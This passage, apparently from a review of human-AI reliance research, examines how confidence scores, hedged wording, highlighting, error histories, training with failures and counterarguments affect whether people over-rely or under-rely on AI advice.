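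A handover request calls for an action and leaves the user little to interpret. It is the right choice when the machine can no longer continue safely and can detect this early enough for a distracted person to look up, understand the situation and act. In a car, late or abrupt takeovers are signs that the request comes too late or that the driver has become too disengaged from driving.

Handover requests can also create overtrust if they work well for a long time. A driver who has received a request before every difficulty may assume that the car is safe whenever it makes no request. Tests of the system should therefore include a failure without a request, staged in a simulator. If drivers respond promptly to requests but do not react to this failure, they have learned to rely too much on the car to detect its own limits, and the introduction to the system needs to describe the failures it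 will not warn them about.

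## Showing uncertainty answer by answer

A system that answers questions can mark the answers most likely to be wrong, much as a car can signal its driver to take over before a difficult stretch of road. These marks give users a reason to doubt some answers more than others, which a permanent caution covering every answer does not.

Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 answers right and shows the same warning with every answer. One user responds by rejecting 30 answers, but can't tell which are wrong and in effect picks them at random. On average, this user rejects 6 wrong answers and 24 right ones, and so accepts 70 percent of the wrong answers (over-reliance) and rejects 30 percent of the right ones (under-reliance). Now suppose the system instead marks 30 answers as uncertain, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. A user who rejects only the marked answers has an over-reliance rate of 25 percent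 and an under-reliance rate of 19 percent. A user who checks the marked answers instead of rejecting them can also keep many of the 15 right answers among them.

The marks help because they appear mostly on wrong answers. If they appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, a user who rejected the marked answers would do no better than with the constant caution.

### Alarms with more than two levels

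Alarms offer a simple version of this idea. An ordinary alarm compares a measurement, such as the vibration of a pump, with a threshold and sounds when the measurement exceeds it. Missing a real fault usually has serious consequences, so designers set the threshold low. Most alarms are then false, and operators may learn to ignore them.

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, applies two or more thresholds to the same measurement. It might show an amber light for a possible fault and a red light for a probable one. Suppose an ordinary alarm sounds 100 times a month and 20 of those alarms are real. A graded version might show amber 80 times, with 6 real faults, and red 20 times, with 14. The operator can stop the pump at once if the light is red, and finish the current task before inspecting the pump if it is amber.

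The graded alarm doesn't need a better sensor, because it only displays information that the ordinary alarm discards. Its weak point is the amber light, which is a false alarm more than nine times in ten. If operators stop responding to it, they will miss six real faults a month that the ordinary alarm also signals. A test of the graded alarm should count how often operators still inspect the pump after an amber light.

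### What "80 percent confident" should mean

A number can express finer differences than two lights. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three common ways to get such a number from a language model. The developer can read the probabilities the model assigned to its words, tell the model to state a percentage with its answer, or ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. The user then sees a percentage or a bar beside the answer.

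A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 answers marked 80 percent, about 80 should be right. Suppose only 60 are, and a user who can answer 70 percent of such questions correctly on her own sees the score and sensibly accepts all 100 answers. She expects 10 more right answers than she would get alone, but she gets 10 fewer. She used the score as its designer intended, so encouraging her to pay closer attention to it would not help.

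The error matters more when accepting a wrong answer does more harm. Suppose rejecting a right answer does one unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does three. If 80 of 100 answers are right, accepting all 100 avoids 80 units of harm and causes 60. If only 60 are right, it avoids 60 units and causes 120.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and average the gaps:

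Expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × |average confidence − share right|)

If half the answers are marked 80 percent and the other half 60 percent, and 60 percent of the answers in each half are right, the error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percentage points. The measure doesn't show whether the system is overconfident or underconfident, so a developer who wants to reduce over-reliance also needs to check the direction of each gap.

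A calibrated score can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a system that is right 80 percent of the time would be calibrated if it marked every answer 80 percent. Researchers measure this separation, called discrimination, with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

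By this measure, language models' confidence is informative but far from perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published values and finds that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that cuts its error rate from 25 percent to 5 percent by withholding low-confidence answers would have to discard more than half of its right answers. For every 100 questions, users would then receive at most 37 right answers and about 2 wrong ones, instead of 75 and 25. The cited studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

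*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores improved the calibration of users' trust but not the accuracy of their decisions, because users could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones with similar scores.

### What people infer from an answer's wording

When a chatbot shows no confidence score, users have to judge its reliability from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements with the models' confidence, measured from their internal probabilities. Across the main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

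When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance. The models' internal confidence did much better:

| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

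On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The models had information about their likely errors that their explanations left out.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People thought an answer was more likely to be right when the wording was more confident. When the researchers selected only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing data, so it does not show how people would respond to a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

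On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve their choices. Most of them knew too little about the subject to find a better answer, even when the wording showed that the model's answer was doubtful. Participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33 percent of cases and the model was right in 39 percent.

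### Hedges in the first person and without a person

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in AI answers on 404 people. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked, including web searches. Most also saw answers from a supposed AI search engine, taken almost word for word from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong.

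One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group worked without AI.

Participants gave no answers of their own before seeing the AI's, so these rates count all questions:

| Group and type of answer | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
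|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 67% | 12% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 56% | 8% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48% | 11% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 67% | 5% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52% | 17% |
| No AI (how often people gave the same wrong answer, or missed the same right one) | 35% | 22% |

Overall accuracy was 64 percent without hedges, 73 percent with first-person hedges and 68 percent with impersonal ones. Only the gain from first-person hedges was statistically significant. People who worked without AI did best, at 74 percent, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

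Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Participants could not have gained anything by simply rejecting hedged answers. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check, which can reveal errors even when the hedges are random. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others.

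Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have the stronger effect, and their overall results support this. On the hedged answers themselves, however, impersonal wording had the larger effect. It lowered over-reliance by 15 points and raised under-reliance by 12, compared with 8 and 3 for first-person wording. The first-person group did better overall partly because it also accepted fewer wrong answers that had no hedge. People may have taken "I'm not sure" as a reason to be careful with all of the system's answers, and "It's not clear" as a reason to be careful only with the answer it introduced.

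Participants' explanations fit this reading. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21 percent of the first-person group mentioned the system's limitations, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future, at 2.9 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.3 for people who saw no hedges and 3.4 for the impersonal group. However, the separate figures for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment would need to confirm the pattern.

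Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers should work better than random ones, but perhaps not by much. If the impersonal hedge had appeared on three quarters of the wrong answers and one quarter of the right ones, and people had reacted to it in the same way, over-reliance would have been about 56 percent instead of 60, and under-reliance 8 percent instead of 11. People might react more strongly once they learned that hedged answers were often wrong, but participants answered eight questions without feedback, so they had no chance to learn this.

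The strength of the wording also matters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by many different phrases. They relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52 percent, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68 percent and "I am certain it's" 96 percent. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, since the rates are all multiples of 4 percent, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. But the choice between "I'm not sure" and "I'm pretty sure" clearly has a large effect on how many people will accept the answer, so developers should measure how often the system is right when it uses each phrase.

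Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, recommends first-person hedges based on the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Its sample wordings range from "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to "I am 60% confident that…". The page also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users. A percentage needs particular care because it implies a precise level of accuracy, which the hedges in the experiment did not.

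### Highlighting the doubtful part

A long answer may contain a single wrong figure, and highlighting can direct the user to it without casting doubt on the rest. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tried highlighting with people choosing a delivery vehicle. Participants used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on GPT-3.5 to find which car in each pair had more cargo space relative to its length.

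In the first experiment, people finished faster with the AI tool than with ordinary search, and chose about as accurately when its information was reliable. In the last comparison, the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car because it confused the figures for seats up and seats down. Many people relied on the wrong figure. In the second experiment, some participants saw information that might be wrong highlighted in colour, based on the model's confidence. They spotted substantially more errors and made more accurate decisions overall than participants who saw no highlighting, while most other measures stayed the same.

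Highlighting suits this task well because a cargo volume is a single fact that the user can look up. It was less suited to the logic questions in Bo and colleagues' experiment, where highlighting uncertain words lowered over-reliance but raised under-reliance. An uncertain word in a logical argument does not necessarily show where the reasoning goes wrong, and the user cannot look up the correct conclusion.

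The signal may also measure the wrong thing. Word-level highlighting often uses the probability with which the model generated each word. When "big", "large" and "sizeable" would all fit, the model may give each a low probability even if it would state the same fact every time. Kim and colleagues point out that users care more about whether a statement is true than about how likely the model was to generate it.

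Villavicencio and colleagues compared highlighting with two coarser displays in an experiment with 192 people. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions. To help them, they were shown answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, four right and four wrong, and they could also follow links or search the web. A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty, and another quarter saw one score for the whole answer, shown as a red bar. Another group saw a diagram that linked the model's main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw words shaded in red, darker where the model had been less certain, and could set a threshold so that only the most uncertain words stood out.

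| What participants saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 55% | 23% | 62% |
| A score for each argument | 52% | 18% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 57% | 11% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading words made participants agree with the AI significantly more often overall, the opposite of dampening. The increase did not depend on whether the answer was right. It may have occurred because most of the text was pale, making the answer look as if it had been checked.

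Participants who saw the diagram were less confident in their own final answers, but they searched the web for fewer of the questions (25 percent, compared with 34 percent in the group without uncertainty information). They searched more often when the AI was wrong (34 percent of those questions) than when it was right (16 percent), while the group without this information showed no significant difference. The diagram therefore seems to have reduced unnecessary searches, but the remaining searches did not help people reject more wrong answers.

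Villavicencio and colleagues suggest two reasons why accuracy did not improve. First, language models' confidence estimates are often too high, even for wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good estimates. Second, the questions were hard to check. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and being very confident in them, but got only half right. Each display also used a different method to calculate uncertainty, so the results don't show which display would work best if their uncertainty estimates were equally accurate.

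### Too many hedges and errors without one

A hedge is of little use if the model adds it to almost every answer. Suppose an assistant hedges 90 of 100 answers, including 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Then 20 percent of the hedged answers are wrong and so are 20 percent of the others, so the hedge doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Users may ignore it, as they might ignore a permanent disclaimer, or become less willing to use the assistant. One of Kim and colleagues' participants called the system "very non-committal in its answers" and didn't feel able to trust it. A developer can detect the problem without a user study by comparing how often the hedge appears on right and wrong answers.

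The opposite failure is a wrong answer that isn't marked as uncertain. In the example that opens this section, 5 of the 70 unmarked answers were wrong. A user who learns that unmarked answers are right 93 percent of the time has good reason to check them less, and will then probably miss all five errors. If those errors are minor, missing them may be acceptable in exchange for catching the other 15. But if one is a dangerous drug dose, the marks could leave the user worse off than a general habit of checking doses would.

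A participant in the first-person group explained, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." The experiment's averages don't show that hedging some answers led people to accept more of the wrong answers that had no hedge. People in the impersonal group accepted 67 percent of those answers, the same share as people who never saw a hedge. But the effect could grow over weeks of use if the hedges are informative, because users would learn to treat answers without one as safe. Since developers often have reasons to prefer confident answers, a test should count wrong answers without a hedge separately and weight them by how much harm they could do.

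### Speed and length as accidental cues

People also infer confidence from features that weren't designed to signal it, such as the speed of a decision. In the first of seven experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each decision, the participants rated how confident the person or robot had seemed, from 0 to 100. They rated faster decisions as more confident, and speed affected their ratings of the robot more than those of the person.

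They also rated the robot as more confident overall, at 54 compared with 46, although the same rules generated both sets of decisions. The difference persisted when the experimenters replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm". It was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population, and it disappeared overall when the task was to recognise emotions in faces. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people see machines as more confident at tasks they expect machines to do well. To test this, they showed participants two algorithms, one much more accurate than the other, and then made both equally accurate. People still rated the previously better algorithm as slightly more confident, at 59 compared with 55.

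In another of the experiments, participants made a choice and could change it after seeing advice from a person or an algorithm. When contradicted, the odds that they would switch were about four times as high if the advice came from an algorithm. The experiment did not vary the speed of the advice, so whether faster advice is more persuasive remains untested. If it is, a chatbot that replies instantly could weaken its own hedge, since its speed may depend on the answer's length or server load as well as the question's difficulty.

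Long explanations can mislead people in a similar way. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure"). Long explanations may therefore weaken a hedge, just as they may weaken a disclaimer. Shortening the explanation when the system's confidence is low would avoid this, but users who want to check the answer would still need its sources.

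## Showing past errors and prompting reflection on them

A confidence score or a hedge applies to a single answer. People can also learn from a system's earlier mistakes and apply that knowledge to answers that have neither. Someone who has seen a translation program drop the word "not" from a contract will probably check its negations from then on.

People also remember a concrete failure more easily than a general statement that failures occur, so showing them one may change their expectations more. However, it helps them tell the system's correct outputs from its errors only if later errors resemble the one they remember.

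### A record of past performance

The simplest method is a performance history, which lists a system's recent cases and how they turned out, or gives its accuracy on different kinds of case. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) gave such a summary to people who were using an image recognition program to look for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. The program was correct on 78 percent of images overall, 90 percent of those with more than five traffic lights, and 62 percent of those with one to four.

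These differences are large, but people can use them only if they can tell which kind of image they are looking at, and the blur hides the traffic lights. The summary also gave figures for daytime or overcast images (75 percent) and images without cars (83 percent). These kinds of image are easier to recognise, but their figures are closer to the average.

The experiment can't show whether the summary helped, because everyone who used the program saw it. In the drone-supervision experiment by de Visser, Momen and colleagues, knowing the agents' performance did make people more accurate when one agent was faulty.

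### Feedback after each answer

Feedback on whether each decision was right lets people who followed wrong advice find out at once. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) combined feedback with payment in an experiment on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments that used logic puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give correct answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, people working alone solved about 46 percent of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71 percent when it was right and about 31 percent when it was wrong.

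The third experiment had 450 participants, who could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one. Of these, 238 earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus a ticket for a 20-dollar lottery, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other 212 received neither payment for accuracy nor feedback. The first two rows below cover only puzzles on which participants opened the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
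|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Under-reliance | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Participants with the bonus and feedback rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0 percent for the others, and also followed more of the right advice. Their d′, calculated from these rates, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others. Few of the warnings and displays in earlier experiments reduced both kinds of error, and none improved discrimination as much.

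But learning about the chatbot's errors may account for only part of this. The same participants also did 22 points better on the puzzle they solved alone, so they were probably thinking harder about everything. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together. Separating their effects would require a group with payment alone and another with feedback alone.

Wrong advice also remained harmful. Among people given the bonus and feedback, the share of puzzles solved was 19 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, compared with 12 points lower in the other group. The people given the bonus and feedback had become better at the puzzles but still failed to use much of that ability when they could ask for an answer.

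Outside an experiment, feedback requires someone to know the right answer soon afterwards. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but a person who asks a chatbot about a will may not discover a mistake for decades.

### Training that includes failures

Training can expose people to failures that would be rare or dangerous in real work. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. All participants learned that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the participants and caught all ten for the others.

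In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the participants who had only heard about failures, 80 percent overlooked this fault until the system was in an extremely critical state, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second overlooked it for that long. The first group had apparently learned from experiencing one missed alarm what they had not learned from the warning. Each group had only about ten people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference at the first missed alarm was too large to be explained by chance.

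The lesson did not carry over to another kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of participants accepted it, with no real difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the reverse pattern, in which people who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while no alarm was sounding. In the drone-supervision experiment, however, doubts about one agent spread to others doing the same job. People may generalise more readily between similar tasks than between two functions of one machine, so training should include each kind of failure that matters.

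Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested how long the effect lasts within a session, using a similar simulation and 88 students. Everyone heard that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect. For half the students, its first diagnosis was wrong. After a run of correct diagnoses, it made another mistake. Two of these 44 students (4.5 percent) accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 (20.4 percent) who had not seen the aid fail before. The effect did not depend significantly on whether the second failure came early or late in the session.

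Training of this kind could make people waste time on unnecessary checks, but this seems to have been a small problem here. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97 percent of the readings needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Operators who can read the gauges also have little reason to reject a correct diagnosis on suspicion alone. Under-reliance could rise more in tasks where people can't check the system's answer this way.

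Training can reduce automation bias, as the drop from 20.4 to 4.5 percent shows. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that the bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is too pessimistic if it means that training has no effect, but the review is right that training does not eliminate the problem. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five had looked at every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five seemed to have taken in little of what they saw.

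### Examples that teach a rule

A few failures chosen at random may not show where a system goes wrong. Mozannar and colleagues (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used an algorithm to pick examples that each represented a larger group of cases. Participants either answered questions about short passages themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

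Fifty participants worked through nine examples. After each one they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, studied two contrasting cases, and wrote down a rule about when to use the AI. They could reread their rules during the 15 test questions. Another 50 had no training but, unlike the trained group, saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the words of an answer matched those of the correct one.

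| | Trained with examples | Untrained, saw the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 49% |

Training helped people recognise questions they could answer better than the AI, but trained participants also left more questions to the AI when it was wrong. The comparison is somewhat biased against the training, because untrained participants could press the button when they saw that the AI agreed with them.

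Only 25 of the 50 trained participants also wrote accurate rules about the AI. The others wrote rules that were too broad (for example, that the AI was good at "people" when it was good only at musicians) or unrelated to the topic. Participants with accurate rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest, but this may be because more attentive people both write better rules and give better answers.

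In their 2023 experiment on traffic lights, Mozannar and colleagues gave participants the rules instead. An algorithm looked for groups of images on which people tended to use the program when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should. A language model then described each group, for instance as uncongested highways at night. Participants tried an example from each group, learned whether they and the program had been right, and read the group's description and advice on whether to use the program. They then repeated the examples they had got wrong.

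These participants identified 82.6 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 77.2 percent for people who had no lessons. A simpler version with examples and feedback but no rules reached 80.4 percent, which was not a significant improvement. The lessons also made people press the button to accept the program's answer more often, on 25.5 percent of images compared with 16.5 percent without lessons. Examples of errors do not necessarily lower trust overall, because they also show where the system does well.

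The same method did not improve participants' scores on multiple-choice exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5. They scored 74.4 percent with the lessons and 75.0 percent without. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already showed when its answers were uncertain, and that participants had less to gain from overruling it because it was much better at the questions than they were.

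### Asking users to find errors

Asking users to look for errors does not always lower their trust, though it might teach them more than only seeing errors would. For *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. They held 551 conversations with it and flagged any problems they noticed. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found any problems.

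Many participants failed to find the problems they had expected in the chatbot. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* explains that they treated a session of trick questions as an audit that the chatbot passed if nothing went wrong. They tended to try obvious tests, such as asking how to commit illegal acts, and to overlook subtler faults, such as implicit social bias.

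Participants in the audit held about two conversations each, so finding no problems should have raised their trust only slightly. If one conversation in 20 would have exposed a problem, someone who held two would have found nothing 90 percent of the time.

Trust also rose among people who did find problems, which is harder to explain. Tolsdorf and colleagues think users judge a chatbot largely by its performance and usefulness. If so, any helpful conversation might raise trust, and the probing may have added little. The study measured perceived trustworthiness, so participants may also have become better at spotting bad answers while thinking more highly of the chatbot.

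A more promising exercise would use errors that the developer already knows about. The user could see five real answers, be told that one is wrong, and try to find it before seeing the solution. Even users who missed the error would know that the system had made one. Developers would still have to test whether the exercise helps people judge new answers.

### Asking users to recall or explain an error

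Prompted reflection requires more of users than watching a failure does. They might have to describe the last time the system misled them, or explain why it went wrong and how they could have noticed. In theory, this should lead them to draw a rule from one incident and apply it to later cases.

None of the experiments described here tests that idea directly. The written rules in the 2021 experiment come closest, but both trained groups had to write them, including the one that saw examples with highlighted words. Nobody saw the same examples without writing rules, so the effect of writing is unknown. A direct test would show everyone the same error, ask only half to explain it, and compare how often each half accepts right and wrong advice.

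Asking users to recall past errors could also backfire. A user who has accepted several wrong answers without noticing will remember no errors and may conclude there were none. Others will remember the most dramatic error, which may be unusual. Showing users one of their own documented mistakes, such as a figure they accepted and later had to correct, avoids both problems.

### When one failure puts people off

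A memorable failure can lower trust too far. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. First impressions also matter. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (Nourani and colleagues, 2021) found that people who saw a system's weaknesses first tended to underestimate it, while those who saw its strengths first tended to over-rely on it.

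Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied how serious an error was and when it occurred. Each of the 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children, and saw a classifier label 14 images. The classifier made at most one mistake, which was always to flag something harmless.

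Average trust in the classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.72 when a serious mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did, although it was equally accurate in both cases. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Individual comparisons between conditions were significant only in the military role.

That reaction is partly sensible when mistakes can do serious harm, but a single image is weak evidence of how often they occur. The participants also made no decisions with the classifier's help, so their ratings don't show whether they would have rejected good advice.

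The evidence on timing is mixed. Participants in the study by Freel and colleagues often forgave an early mistake if the classifier then did well. In the spacecraft simulation, the students' trust was still lower than the other group's after 15 correct diagnoses. But they later caught more errors without taking significantly longer, so their lower trust helped them. Their trust would have been too low only if they had begun to reject correct diagnoses or stopped using the aid.

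### Ten past cases in the right proportion

One way to avoid a misleading first impression is to show errors as often as they really occur. Suppose an accounting program reads the total from each invoice. The developer checks 500 past invoices, finds that the program misread 100 of them, and builds an introduction from ten cases:

| Kind of invoice | Checked | Misread | Shown in the introduction | Misread cases shown |
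|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 150 | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| In a foreign currency | 100 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| All others | 250 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

New users see each invoice with the program's reading and decide whether to accept it before they see the correct total. In the fourth case the program has read a handwritten £170 as £110, and in the seventh it has entered Swedish kronor as pounds. Neither error comes first or last, where it might have too much influence. The introduction then ends with this text:

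> The program read eight of these ten totals correctly, the same share as in the 500 invoices we checked. In those 500, it misread 40 percent of handwritten totals, 30 percent of totals in foreign currencies and 4 percent of the rest. Compare every handwritten or foreign-currency total with the original invoice.

A user who follows this advice checks half of the invoices and can catch 90 percent of the errors. Users need to see the correctly read handwritten invoices as much as the misread one, because otherwise they might conclude that the program can't read handwriting at all.

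An introduction that frightens users could be just as truthful. Suppose the program once read a printed bill for £900 as £90,000. Users who saw only that error might go back to typing every total themselves, or might check printed invoices closely and let the handwritten ones through. The error is still costly enough to mention, but the introduction should also give its frequency, 1 in 500, and a specific rule for it, such as checking every total above £10,000.

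Ten cases are too few to show the errors of a very reliable program. If it misread only 1 percent of totals, a representative set of ten would usually contain no errors and might encourage the overtrust it was supposed to prevent. The developer would then have to show a few errors separately and say plainly that they are rare.

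## Counterarguments and pauses at moments of high trust

A designer could wait until a particular user's trust is very high, then show a reason why the system's advice might be wrong or make the user pause before accepting it. Trust changes during the work, and not in the same way for everyone. After 20 decisions, one user may accept whatever the system recommends while another has stopped reading its advice. An introduction that shows users the system's past errors can't be adjusted for these changes, because everyone sees the same one before starting.

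One reason to intervene only when trust is too high is that interventions take time. If a counterargument takes 15 seconds to read and someone makes 100 decisions a day, reading one for every decision takes 25 minutes. Reading one only for the 20 decisions where trust is too high takes five. According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025), researchers are increasingly interested in systems that choose when to show information about their reliability, because constantly monitoring that information can add to people's workload.

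Intervening every time can also do harm. Someone who already rejects too much good advice may reject even more after reading arguments against it. People may also stop reading a counterargument that always appears, just as they may stop noticing a permanent disclaimer. The experiments below were too short to show this directly.

### Thirty decisions with a trust rating after each

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested this idea on people who made 30 decisions in a row. Each time, participants answered on their own, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. The researchers treated each rating as the participant's trust at the start of the next decision.

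Members of the public answered school science questions with two options and were right 67 percent of the time on their own. One version of the AI was right 71 percent of the time on these questions and stated its confidence accurately, while the other was right 64 percent of the time and overstated its confidence. Doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients and were right 74 percent of the time on their own. They worked only with an AI that stated its confidence accurately.

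In a first study, without any intervention, doctors relied on the AI more when they trusted it more. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise. These rates count only cases in which the AI contradicted the doctor's first answer. Dolan reports a similar pattern in the experiments on cognitive surrender, where participants with more general trust in technology were more likely to surrender to the chatbot.

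Across the three combinations of task and AI, the correlation between trust and over-reliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. These correlations overstate how well a trust rating predicts a single decision, because they were calculated from the average over-reliance at each trust level. They also don't prove that high trust caused the mistakes. A participant who knows little science will see the AI do better than they do and come to trust it more, but they would have had trouble spotting its errors even if they had trusted it less.

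The doctors also rejected 40 percent of the correct diagnoses that contradicted them, even with the low-trust moments left out, so over-reliance was not their main problem. A counterargument that only made them warier could easily have done more harm than good.

### Arguing against the AI's own answer

Srinivasan and Thomason then recruited new participants and divided them into three groups. The first group saw no counterarguments, the second saw one whenever the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, and the third saw them only after rating their trust at 9 or 10. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 doctors for the diagnoses.

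The language model GPT-4o had written the counterarguments in advance. In one example, the AI correctly diagnoses acute laryngitis in a seven-year-old boy. The counterargument keeps that diagnosis but adds that his pain is in the right tonsil and under the jaw, which might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis. GPT-4o had to give one or two reasons against every answer, even when it agreed with the answer, so a counterargument did not indicate that the advice was wrong. The counterarguments could help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if people found the arguments against wrong answers more convincing than those against right ones.

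At moments of high trust, over-reliance was 10 to 23 percent lower in the group with selective counterarguments than in the group with none, depending on the task and the AI. Total inappropriate reliance, the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, was 19 to 36 percent lower, and final accuracy was 8 to 20 percent higher. All these differences were statistically significant.

The paper does not specify whether these figures are percentages or percentage points. If over-reliance starts at 50 percent, a 20 percent reduction lowers it to 40 percent, while a 20-point reduction lowers it to 30 percent. All three ranges are compatible with either reading, so it is safer to assume the smaller effect, a relative reduction.

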